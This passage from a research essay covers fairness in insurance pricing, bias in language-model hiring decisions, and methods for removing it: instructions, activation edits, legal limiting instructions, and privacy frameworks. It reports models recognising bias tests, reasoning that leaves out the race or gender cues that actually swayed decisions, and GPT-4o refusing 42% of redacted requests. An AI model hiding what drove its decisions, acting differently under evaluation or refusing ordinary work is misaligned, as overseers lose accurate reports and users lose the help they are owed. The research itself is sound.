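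This is a good reason not to treat every group gap as evidence of a proxy, but it doesn't show that the gap of 60 is acceptable. Lindholm and colleagues take the division between permitted and protected facts as given by law or social norms, and someone who objects to the gap may think the law permits too much.

### A price that doesn't respond to the attribute

Under the discrimination-free price, family car drivers pay 150 although their average cost is 120, so they subsidise sports car drivers. Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, try to avoid this subsidy by keeping the expected cost fixed for each set of permitted facts. They then change the probabilities of different outcomes as little as possible, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, until a small proportional change in the protected attribute no longer affects the price.

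If the price is just the expected cost, however, keeping that cost fixed produces the unaware price. The price would still be 180 for sports cars and 120 for family cars. The method can change prices only when they include something besides the expected cost, such as an extra charge based on the worst 10% of outcomes. Miao and Pesenti leave indirect discrimination for future research, so their method isn't a substitute for the discrimination-free price when proxies are the concern.

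Their measure of sensitivity also depends on which number, d, the insurer assigns to each group. In a simple case where the price is an expected cost that rises in proportion to d, the sensitivity is proportional to the average d among customers with the same x. If men are coded as +1 and women as −1, and there are equal numbers of each, that average is zero, so the price counts as insensitive however much sex affects cost. Coding women as 0 instead would make the same price sensitive.

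A solution may also not exist, particularly when several attributes are protected. For such cases, Miao and Pesenti propose a compromise between separate solutions for each attribute. In a simulated car insurance portfolio with sex and marital status protected, the compromise reduced total sensitivity from 3.07 to 1.64.

### When using the attribute removes the bias

In the car market, ignoring the group made the price depend on group membership through the car. Kusner and colleagues describe a case where an insurer can fix this by explicitly using group membership. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. One racial group likes red cars more than others do, but its members are no more aggressive and have no more accidents.

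In an invented example, two groups of drivers are the same size, and half of each drives aggressively. Aggressive drivers cost the insurer 200 and calm ones 100. In group A, 90% of aggressive drivers and 60% of calm drivers have red cars. In group B, the figures are 40% and 10%. The insurer can't observe aggression.

| | Red car | Other car | Average paid by A | Average paid by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
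| Full price, group A | 160 | 120 | 150 | |
| Full price, group B | 180 | 140 | | 150 |
| Unaware price | 165 | 135 | 157.5 | 142.5 |
| Discrimination-free price | 170 | 130 | 160 | 140 |

Red cars are common in group A, so owning one is weaker evidence of aggression there. An insurer that knows the group can allow for this. Both groups then pay 150 on average, and equally aggressive drivers pay the same on average in either group. An insurer that ignores the group charges group A an average of 15 more than group B, although both groups cost it the same.

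The discrimination-free price does even worse, with a gap of 20, because averaging over the groups removes the correction. Lindholm and colleagues say that causal arguments can justify their formula if claims arise in a certain way. In the red car case, a hidden trait affects both the car and the accidents, and the formula can't separate its effect from the group's. An insurer therefore needs an account of what causes what, as well as the formulas, to choose between the three prices.

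Kusner and colleagues build such an account into their definition of fairness. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for someone with facts x and group a, and for any other group a′,

P(Ŷ_a(U) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ_a′(U) = y | x, a)

for every possible decision y. Ŷ is the decision, and U stands for background factors that the group doesn't cause, such as aggression. The calculation starts by inferring U from what is known about the person. It then changes the group and works out everything that would have changed as a result, including the decision.

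This test differs from swapping "man" for "woman" in a loan file and leaving the rest alone, because if the applicant's sex affected their career, the counterfactual file would also describe a different career. In the simplest version of the red car case, a driver's liking for red equals their aggression plus an amount that depends on their group. Subtracting that amount leaves the aggression, and a price based on aggression is fair. But the insurer has to know each customer's group to quote this price, whereas the discrimination-free price requires it only for the records used to build the rule.

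Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to meet their definition, with increasingly strong assumptions. The first is to use only facts that the protected attribute doesn't affect, directly or through other facts. This requires little causal knowledge, but there may be no such facts. The second is to assume a hidden cause, such as a student's knowledge, and estimate it from the facts it influences. The third is to assume exact equations, with an error term for whatever the attribute doesn't explain, and base the decision on the error term.

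"Counterfactual Fairness" describes a test on 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. The researchers believed race and sex had affected all of these, so they could not use the cautious approach, which allows only information that race and sex have not affected. For the third approach, they predicted each student's exam score and earlier grades from race and sex alone, then used the differences between the actual and predicted results to predict first-year grades.

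| Method | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| All facts, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Remainder after race and sex | 0.918 |

The fairer methods predicted first-year grades less accurately, but Kusner and colleagues considered those grades biased too. A method that removed this bias should predict the grades less well, so the table probably overstates the real loss of accuracy.

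The assumptions are a bigger difficulty. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of equations can fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not generally show which set is right. The third approach assumes, for example, that a student who scored three points above the average for their race and sex would also have scored three points above the average in another group, which nobody can observe. To check whether the ordinary methods were counterfactually fair, the researchers had to assume that their own model of hidden knowledge was true.

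If the background factors are unrelated to group, decisions based only on them will have the same distribution in every group. Some researchers have concluded that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity, the requirement that groups have equal rates of each outcome. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this, and demographic parity clearly does not imply counterfactual fairness. A lender could approve the best-qualified half of the men and the worst-qualified half of the women, which gives equal approval rates but treats individuals very differently. Dwork and colleagues similarly warn that a company could deliberately choose the wrong members of a group to give that group a bad record.

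### Blocking only some causes

Counterfactual fairness may remove more than a lawmaker wants. In Miao and Pesenti's simulated portfolio, men tend to drive more hours than women, and more hours mean higher costs. If sex causes the difference in hours, full counterfactual fairness requires the insurer to estimate how many hours a woman would have driven had she been a man, and to set a price that doesn't depend on that difference. Many people would think it fair to charge for the hours she actually drives.

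Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness separate the influence of sex into causal paths and block only those that someone has judged unfair. The insurer could then let sex affect the price through driving hours but not in any other way. The discrimination-free price gives a similar result in this example, since it charges for hours at their own cost and averages over sex. Araiza Iturria, Hardy and Marriott (2024) have applied path-specific fairness to insurance, according to Zhang and colleagues.

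A path-based rule requires a moral judgement about every path, and data can't supply that judgement. The insurer must also record driving hours accurately and know of any hidden trait that affects both hours and accidents, as aggression affected both colour and accidents in the red car case. Even then, the data may not be enough to determine how much influence each path has.

A single fact can also reflect both fair and unfair influences. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an applicant's chance of repaying a loan depends on having a job, which in turn depended on the applicant's qualifications and on whether the employer was prejudiced. A lender may want to consider the qualifications and ignore the prejudice, but the loan file may show only whether the applicant has a job.

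## Attributes that models infer for themselves

An insurer that deletes sex from its records still sets prices based on an implicit guess about sex, because past costs reflect who the customers were. A language model can guess a single applicant's sex without any customer records. It learned from its training text to associate first names, colleges and hobbies with groups of people, and those associations are already in its weights when it reads a résumé.

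Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested whether such guesses affect decisions. They gave Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, short profiles of university applicants. Each profile listed a name, a grade average, and the number of clubs and recommendation letters, but not race. The researchers ran the model on one applicant and copied part of its activations into a run on a second applicant. They searched for the part that made the model decide as if the second applicant had the first one's name. Copying the best part they found gave the same decision as actually changing the name in 85% of test cases, compared with about half by chance. Gemma had therefore inferred something from the name and was using it. The researchers call this race, though names can also suggest class.

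A model may infer an attribute of the user but not report it when asked. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) looked at conversations in which users never said who they were. When a conversation included stereotypes about a group, probes of the model's activations showed its representation of the user shifting towards that group. When asked directly about the user, the models named the group at most 2% of the time.

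### What an anonymised résumé still reveals

Some employers remove names from applications to prevent bias. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested what the rest of a résumé reveals about applicants in Singapore. They collected 100 job descriptions and had a language model write a nameless résumé for each. They then made 40 versions of each résumé, keeping the qualifications the same but adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. One version might mention Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Malay and volunteering at a mosque.

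Language models could identify both ethnicity and gender from these sections almost perfectly. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's F1 scores, averaged over the groups, as the researchers added one kind of detail at a time. An F1 score is high only if the model finds most members of a group and rarely puts anyone else in it. A perfect score is 1.

| Details in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
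| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Gemini could infer ethnicity from languages alone, but it inferred gender from a combination of weaker clues. Deleting the languages might not hide ethnicity, because other details, such as mosque volunteering or Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian dance, would presumably reveal it too. This is untested, because the other details always appeared alongside the languages.

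Eighteen models then judged the résumés in two ways. In the first, they chose between each version and the original résumé, which had no added section. The win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. In the second, the models scored every résumé out of 100, and the researchers counted the jobs in which each group had a top-scoring résumé. The groups that had one most and least often differed by 6.3 points.

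The models broadly agreed on the order of the eight groups, which suggests that the gap between the highest and lowest was not due to chance alone. Chinese men ranked highest on average in both tests, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to rank lowest. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups when the models gave scores, but only among Chinese and Caucasian candidates in the direct comparisons.

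Tan and colleagues also report much larger departures from their ideal of equal treatment, but these are harder to interpret as bias. Under that ideal, all 41 résumés for a job would tie for the top score, so every group would have a top-scoring résumé in every job. On average, a group had one in only about 30% of jobs. A single point out of 100 can break a tie, so this figure partly reflects how finely a model scores.

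Asking the models to give reasons before deciding did not reduce the gap between groups, which rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring. Some models improved and others got worse, and the overall increase was not statistically significant, so there is little evidence that giving reasons either reduces this bias or reliably increases it.

The added details may also have affected the decisions directly. An employer in Singapore might value Mandarin even when the job doesn't require it, and a robotics club suggests technical interests. The groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, which makes job skills less likely to be the whole explanation. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, and human volunteers identified the groups almost perfectly from them. Real résumés will usually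 give weaker clues, so the gaps are not estimates of discrimination in real hiring.

Some clues are hard to remove because they are spread throughout the text. Arcuschin and colleagues found that race, gender, English proficiency and the formality of an applicant's writing could change models' decisions, usually without appearing in their reasoning. In a hiring task, the reasoning model QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 percentage points, mostly without giving this as a reason. Several other models openly cited Spanish, which would be a good reason to prefer someone in many jobs.

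### How much names matter in newer models

An instruction to disregard an applicant's name can remove the name's influence only if it has one, and that influence has changed a lot over time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose White applicants for interview 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White applicants, and nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the later models favoured women or showed no clear gap.

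Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 group comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with White names on a five-point scale, which may be a small real effect or chance. In the rankings, an applicant's position in the list mattered at least as much as any group difference.

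These models could often tell that they were taking a test. When shown one application under four different names, they tied the candidates every time, and in 89% of cases they described the request, unprompted, as a test of bias. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a preference. In a disguised version, where the applications varied in quality, the models described the request as a test of bias, unprompted, only 2% of the time, and the group differences were still not significant.

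Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, likewise found that names, including those associated with particular castes in India, caused little or no bias in four models reading 210 résumés. The models did change their choice between two résumés depending on which came first.

Names may therefore have become a weak test of what models do with inferred attributes. Tan and colleagues found that models favored men when scoring résumés, whereas most name experiments found a preference for women. Perhaps developers have trained models to be careful with names but not with hobbies, though the hobbies also supplied information that a name doesn't. If a model shows no name gap to begin with, a tester who adds an instruction will still find no gap, and could easily conclude that the instruction worked.

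### Telling a model to ignore what it has inferred

The best-known early success is in Tamkin, Askell and colleagues' *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), the source of Christian and Mazor's scenarios. Claude 2.0 answered 70 kinds of yes/no question about people described in a paragraph. The discrimination score was the average difference in the log-odds of a yes between a group and 60-year-old white men. With no instruction, Claude favoured women and people who weren't white, and was less favourable to people over 60. The race and gender effects were mostly smaller when a name implied the person's race and gender.

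One of the most successful instructions said that the prompt included the full profile only because of "a technical quirk in our system". It added that using protected characteristics was illegal, and asked Claude to imagine a profile without them. The average discrimination score fell to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into about 54%. Claude's decisions correlated about 92% with those it made without the instruction.

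That correlation doesn't show that Claude made the decisions it would have made without the demographic information. It was measured against decisions that did use the information, and shifting every decision by the same amount wouldn't change it. Tamkin and colleagues therefore showed only that instructions could greatly reduce group gaps in this model.

Nguyen and Tan tried similar but shorter instructions on Gemma 2B. To measure bias, they gave each set of qualifications an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name in turn, and calculated the standard deviation of the four decisions, multiplied by 100. A profile scores 0 if all four decisions agree and 50 if the model accepts two of the names and rejects two. The bias score is the average over all the profiles. The table also shows the share of applicants that Gemma accepted.

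| Instruction added to the prompt | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 8.6 | 64% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | 30% | 20.3 | 44% |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | 42% | 20.6 | 28% |
| Very important that demographics have no influence | 5.5 | 4% | 0 | 0% |
| Affirmative action should have no bearing | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

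The two instructions not to discriminate raised the bias score by 45% to 141%. The others lowered it only because Gemma rejected nearly everyone, which leaves little room for a gap between groups but makes the model useless for hiring. Llama 3.2 3B, the other small model in the study, usually did the opposite and accepted nearly everyone.

These results don't show how models usually respond. Both models were very small, and the researchers chose prompts that produced racial differences because they wanted to study the cause. The Gemma admissions prompt also described a university that accepts only 1% of applicants, which may have made it easier to push the model towards rejecting everyone.

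In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested larger models with an instruction against making the inference. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, scored 60 Japanese résumés from 1 to 10. Each résumé appeared under 12 male and 12 female first names with the same surname. One version of the prompt included an instruction to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender" and specifically not to infer gender from the name.

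Without the instruction, female names received 0.162 points more on average. With it, they received 0.137 points more, so about 85% of the gap remained. The reduction was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 0.068 points, or about 40% of the original gap, so the instruction may have helped a little. In Llama 3.3 70B, however, the preference for women was clearer with the instruction than without it.

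The researchers also replaced the name with a marker labelling it as private. In the four models they could analyse, this removed nearly all of the gap (0.135 of 0.139 points). This was to be expected, because the résumés were otherwise the same for both sexes, so removing the name made the male and female prompts identical. Single scores were also noisy, as the models gave different scores to identical prompts in 17% of comparisons.

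When the name is the only clue, removing it is clearly better than asking a model to ignore it. But real applications from men and women also differ in other ways, as the résumés in Singapore did, and this experiment can't show how much bias would remain in those applications after names were removed. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the privacy marker used for redaction, so the researchers had to leave the model out of that comparison.

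### Why the results differ

A fourth experiment, by Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. Neither asking for reasons nor telling the models to be fair and to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion reduced gender bias consistently. The four experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

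| Experiment | Models | What the model read | Measure | Result of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | A paragraph about a person | Log-odds of "yes" | Much smaller group gaps |
| Nguyen and Tan | Gemma 2B, Llama 3.2 3B | A name and a few qualifications | Variation in yes/no decisions between names | More bias, or nearly the same answer for everyone |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Five larger models | A full résumé | Score from 1 to 10 | Little or no reduction |
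| Gerszberg and colleagues | Seven older models | A full résumé | Statistical significance of gender differences | No consistent reduction |

The choice of model clearly matters. A sentence that made Gemma reject every job applicant made Llama accept almost all of them. Wording matters too, at least for small models, as Gemma's two kinds of failure show. The instruction that worked on Claude 2.0 was longer than Nguyen and Tan's and explicitly asked for the decision the model would make from a redacted profile. These differences might explain some of its success, but a similar request took Christian and Mazor's models furthest from their blinded decisions.

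Gerszberg and colleagues found that most models rated women as better qualified and were more likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less than men. An instruction that pushed such a model towards women would narrow the pay gap but widen the hiring gap. The study's measure of success is also rather weak because it relies on p-values, which depend on sample size as well as the size of the gap. Asking the models for reasons had the side effect of making them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

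Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested the effect of realism directly in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They kept the models and anti-bias instructions the same and varied how much information about the job the prompt included.

### Adding details about a real employer

Karvonen and Marks took real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and had models decide whether to interview each candidate. They tried four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and averaged the results. In the simple version of the task, the open models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points.

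They then added the name and location of a company, such as Meta or General Motors, and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to "only accept candidates in the top 10%". These details led to differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, although every prompt still contained an anti-bias instruction. In Mistral Small 24B, for example, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

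The details interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. With the description of Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to reason first, then returned when the prompt also demanded the top 10%. (For that last test, the researchers had to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

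Meta's careers page mentions people from all backgrounds, which could have encouraged the models to favour minority candidates. But similar gaps remained when the researchers deleted all such phrases. Alternatively, the extra details may have changed which candidates were borderline. If a model accepts nearly everyone in the simple task, interview rates can't differ much even if the name affects its judgement, just as the judges in Wistrich and colleagues' study convicted too rarely in one case to show a clear drop. Comparing log-odds in the two versions would help to distinguish this effect from a real increase in the influence of names.

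The experiment also can't show what share of the influence remained despite the instructions, because that would require knowing the gap in the realistic task without any instruction. It does show that an instruction that seems to work in a simple test may leave a substantial gap in a more realistic one. Most of the tests that found no name bias in newer models used short prompts, so more detailed prompts might reveal gaps in those models too.

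Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning, either by searching for related words or by having GPT-4o review it. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which is trained in extended reasoning, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name changed the decision on 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

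A gap also appeared when the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same cities but have mostly White students. A college also signals prestige and other things besides race, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

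### Editing race and gender in the activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the inference inside the model. They assumed that differences in race or gender lie mostly along one direction in the activations, and set every applicant to the same neutral point along that direction.

To find the direction for race, they ran the model on Tamkin and colleagues' short profiles, some with White-associated names and some with Black-associated names. Let r₁ and r₂ be the average activations for the two groups in one layer, and let σ be the standard deviation of each activation. The direction is

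d = (r₁ − r₂) / σ

where each number in the difference has its own σ. Dividing by σ stops activations that vary a lot for other reasons from dominating the direction. They then scaled d to a length of 1, which gives u, and found the point halfway between the two groups:

b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u)

Finally, for any new activations v, the edit is

new v = v − (v·u)u + b·u

This edit has the same form as Minder and colleagues' edit of Llama. It replaces v·u, the component along the race direction, with a fixed value, here the midpoint b.

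In an invented example, profiles with White-associated names average 5 along u and those with Black-associated names average 1, so b is 3. One applicant's activations measure 4.6 along u and another's measure 0.8, and the edit sets both to 3. If the first applicant's experience is encoded in other directions, the model can still use it.

The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every token and layer. They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero had badly damaged the Gemma 3 models. Zero can be far from the values a model normally computes, while the midpoint lies between two values it computes often.

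In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all cases, including the realistic tasks where instructions had failed. It also worked on the college test, even though the researchers had used names to find the direction. This makes it more likely that race explained at least part of the preference for some colleges.

General ability, as measured by the MMLU test of academic knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B, and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In tasks that had shown little bias to begin with, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points, though the share of individual decisions that changed may have been larger.

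Editing has also done better than prompting in models that read images. *DSO* (2025) reports that, in a hiring task, an instruction lowered one such model's average bias only from 35.2% to 34.6%. An edit optimised to reduce bias lowered it to 17.6%, but accuracy on unambiguous questions fell from 94.8% to 91.8%.

### How far an edit carries over

Nguyen and Tan's results are less encouraging about using the same edit in different tasks. They edited the part of Gemma's activations that had let them swap one applicant's apparent race for another's. This part covered 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in one layer, and only at the last token of the prompt. To remove the differences between applicants, they replaced each applicant's values in those dimensions with the average.

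| Where they found the race dimensions | Where they used them | Bias score before and after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Admissions | 13.5, 5.8 | +5 points |
| Hiring | Hiring | 8.6, 5.3 | +2 points |
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.3, 2.7 | +4 points |
| Admissions, in prose | Admissions, as a bulleted list | 9.5, 3.1 | −37 points |
| Admissions, race implied by the name | Admissions, race stated | 22.3, 4.8 | +21 points |

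The edit seemed to transfer from admissions to hiring, but only part of the improvement can be due to finding the race dimensions, because deleting 500 random dimensions also reduced the hiring score, from 7.3 to 4.0. When the same admissions profile appeared as a bulleted list, the edit made Gemma reject nearly everyone. When race was stated outright, replacing all the activations at that point with their average worked about as well as the edit, so targeting the race dimensions offered no clear advantage. The method transferred even less well in Llama.

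Karvonen and Marks's edit, by contrast, transferred from short invented profiles to long real résumés. Their models were much larger, and they edited every layer and token, using one direction per attribute. Any of these differences could explain why it worked better, but neither study varied them one at a time. An employer who changes the layout of an application form would therefore be wise to test the edit again.

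Even a successful edit may leave information about race in the activations. Because of the division by σ, u usually doesn't point exactly along the difference between the two groups' averages, so some of that difference remains. Race could also appear in patterns that no single direction captures. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) is one attempt to remove such patterns. To check for remaining information, the researchers train a new classifier on the edited activations and see whether it can recover the attribute, which is a stricter test than reusing the original probe. The remaining information may not affect any decision, but the model could use it in a different task.

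An edit also affects only the attributes that somebody has looked for. Karvonen and Marks compared Black with White and male with female, so their edit wasn't designed for age, disability, Singapore's ethnic groups or formal writing. It can't distinguish a preference for Mandarin speakers based on ethnicity from one based on a useful skill. It also requires access to the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to customers who use their models over the internet. Those customers can change the prompt or remove information from the résumé, but they can't edit what the model infers from the rest.

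## How to state a restriction on use

A lender can't delete a fact that its assistant needs for some tasks, such as the marital status it uses to address letters. The lender instead needs a rule that allows that use and forbids others. American courts have relied on such rules since the nineteenth century, and have also had to decide when a rule isn't enough protection.

### Limiting instructions in American law

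Federal Rule of Evidence 105 applies when evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, or against one party but not another. If a party asks in time, the court "must restrict the evidence to its proper scope and instruct the jury accordingly" (CustomsMobile, *Rule 105*). The rule doesn't define the proper scope, so the judge has to take it from other rules of evidence.

The judge can also exclude the evidence under Rule 403 if its risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. A committee note in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence* links this rule to Rule 105. In practice, judges are less likely to exclude evidence when they can give an instruction instead. Stetson University's lesson for trial lawyers calls Rule 105 the most powerful of the rules because it can justify admitting almost anything, as long as the law presumes that jurors follow instructions.

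*Bruton v. United States* (1968) made an exception to that presumption. George Bruton and William Evans stood trial together for an armed postal robbery. Evans had confessed to a postal inspector and named Bruton as his accomplice but didn't testify, so Bruton's lawyer couldn't question him. The judge told the jury to use the confession only against Evans. The Supreme Court held that the instruction did not protect Bruton's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. It accepted that jurors can often follow such instructions, but thought the risk that they wouldn't was too great here and the consequences for Bruton too serious.

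Later cases asked whether editing the confession could make an instruction sufficient. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed them in *Samia v. United States* (2023):

| Case | How the confession referred to the other defendant | Was the instruction enough? |
|---|---|---|
| *Bruton* (1968) | By name | No |
| *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987) | Not at all | Yes |
| *Gray v. Maryland* (1998) | With the word "deleted" in place of the name | No |
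| *Samia* (2023) | As the "other person" | Yes |

Adam Samia, Carl Stillwell and Joseph Hunter stood trial together for the murder of an estate agent in the Philippines. Stillwell had told federal agents that he drove the van in which she died and that Samia shot her. At the trial, an agent testified that Stillwell had described how "the other person he was with" pulled the trigger. The judge told the jurors to consider this only against Stillwell. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the edited confession and the instruction together were enough, because the confession did not directly implicate Samia.

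Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the jurors would have known at once who the other person was. There were only three defendants, and the prosecution had told the jury that Hunter hired the other two to do the killing. Kagan would have asked what a jury could readily work out from the confession, while the majority looked mainly at its wording. An editor who deletes "woman" from a loan file but leaves the first name would do reasonably well on the majority's test but badly on Kagan's.

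The majority had a practical reason for not going further. In a criminal trial, all the prosecution's evidence is to some extent "mutually reinforcing", so a judge would have to examine the whole case to find every way jurors might identify Samia. Removing every proxy from a loan file presents the same difficulty.

These cases also show how editing can go wrong. In *Gray*, the Court thought that an obvious gap would make jurors look at the defendant to fill it, and that the judge's instruction would explain the gap. An edit that leaves no gap can change the meaning. If the agent had left the other person out of Stillwell's confession altogether, Stillwell might have seemed to be alone in the van with the victim, and therefore the killer.

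The Court treats indirect references differently partly because of a guess about psychology. In *Richardson*, it suggested that an instruction may stop jurors from starting an inference, leaving them nothing to forget. That could be true when the inference takes effort. It is less convincing if jurors build a story from all the evidence as they hear it, since they may make the connection before the judge tells them not to.

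### Why courts presume that jurors obey

Courts' presumption that jurors follow instructions rests partly on respect for jurors, not only on a belief that they are good at it. In a phrase from 1880 that *Samia* repeats, courts decline to treat jurors as "too ignorant to comprehend" instructions or too careless to respect them.

Another reason is that much of the law of evidence depends on jurors following instructions about how they may use information. American courts let jurors hear about an earlier conviction that matters only for the sentence, and tell them not to use it to decide guilt. They also tell them not to hold a defendant's silence against him. If police obtain a statement without giving the required warnings, jurors may consider it when judging whether to believe the defendant's testimony, but not as evidence of guilt. Wissler and Saks's mock jurors failed to follow a similar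 instruction to use evidence only to judge credibility, not guilt. A court that took this failure as typical would have to reconsider many other rules.

Finally, the alternatives have drawbacks. Separate trials for Samia and Stillwell would have cost more public money and could have produced inconsistent verdicts. They can also make victims relive what happened, and they favour whoever is tried last, because that defendant has already seen the prosecution's case. The prosecution could instead have given up the confession, but the Court considered confessions too important for that.

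Many judges have doubted the presumption even while applying it. Sklansky quotes Judge Learned Hand, who thought limiting instructions demanded "a mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers, and Judge Jerome Frank, who called the presumption a "judicial lie". Sklansky thinks this cynicism is itself harmful, because if everyone assumes that instructions are an empty ritual, nobody has much reason to fix the ones that make no sense.

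The case for presuming obedience is weaker with language models. A developer can check whether a model obeys without disrespecting it, and can usually give one copy of the model a file containing the fact and another copy the same file without it. This works like holding separate trials but is easier to arrange.

### Noninterference

Computer scientists have a precise way to say that information must not affect a particular output. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference for computer systems with several users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see.

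For a lending assistant, let s be the applicant's marital status and x everything else in the file. The credit decision satisfies noninterference if

decision(x, s) = decision(x, s′)

for every file x and every pair of values s and s′, such as "married" and "divorced". If the model's answers vary from run to run, the probability of each answer has to be the same. The condition applies to one output at a time, so the assistant can write "Dear Mrs Patel" to one applicant and "Dear Ms Patel" to another while making the same decision about both. This makes it a natural way to express a limiting instruction.

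Noninterference is stricter than a zero group gap because it must hold on every file, not just on average. But it doesn't guarantee the blinded decision. An assistant that refused every applicant whose file gave any marital status would satisfy the equation. Counting "not stated" as one of the values of s fixes this, because the decision must then also match the one the assistant would make with the field empty.

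The equation also says nothing about proxies, since it keeps x fixed, so an insurer's unaware price satisfies it perfectly.

Language models can violate noninterference without revealing anything in words, as they did with Fairoze and colleagues' secret numbers.

### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum started by asking instead whether information should reach a particular person at all. Her theory judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and on what terms the sender passes it on. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting.

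For example, a patient tells a doctor which blood pressure drug she takes. She is both the sender and the subject, the doctor is the recipient, the information is medical, and the terms are that the doctor keeps it confidential. If the doctor tells the patient's bank, the fact is the same but the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed, and most people would object.

The terms can include a restriction on use. An applicant might tell a lender her marital status on the understanding that the lender will use it only to address letters. Contextual integrity explains why using it to set her interest rate would be wrong, but noninterference lets the lender check whether the rate changes when only her marital status does.

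### What assistants reveal from stored memories

Many assistants now store facts from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) tests whether models reveal such facts only where appropriate. It uses ten fictional people, each with about 147 personal facts, such as a bonus, a diagnosis or a divorce. The models wrote messages on each person's behalf for about 46 tasks, including applying for a loan and negotiating a lease.

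GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task, answering repeatedly in the roles of three people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept a label only when all the answers agreed. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a loan application, where income is necessary and medical history is inappropriate. The average task had about seven necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones.

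The violation score is the share of facts that a model reveals at least once where it shouldn't, across all tasks and five attempts at each. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model includes. Both matter because a model could avoid every violation by revealing nothing, but it would then be useless.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on newer models, using new labels produced by GPT-5.5. These labels probably favour GPT-5.5, and because they are new, the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

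| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| *Original labels* | | |
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
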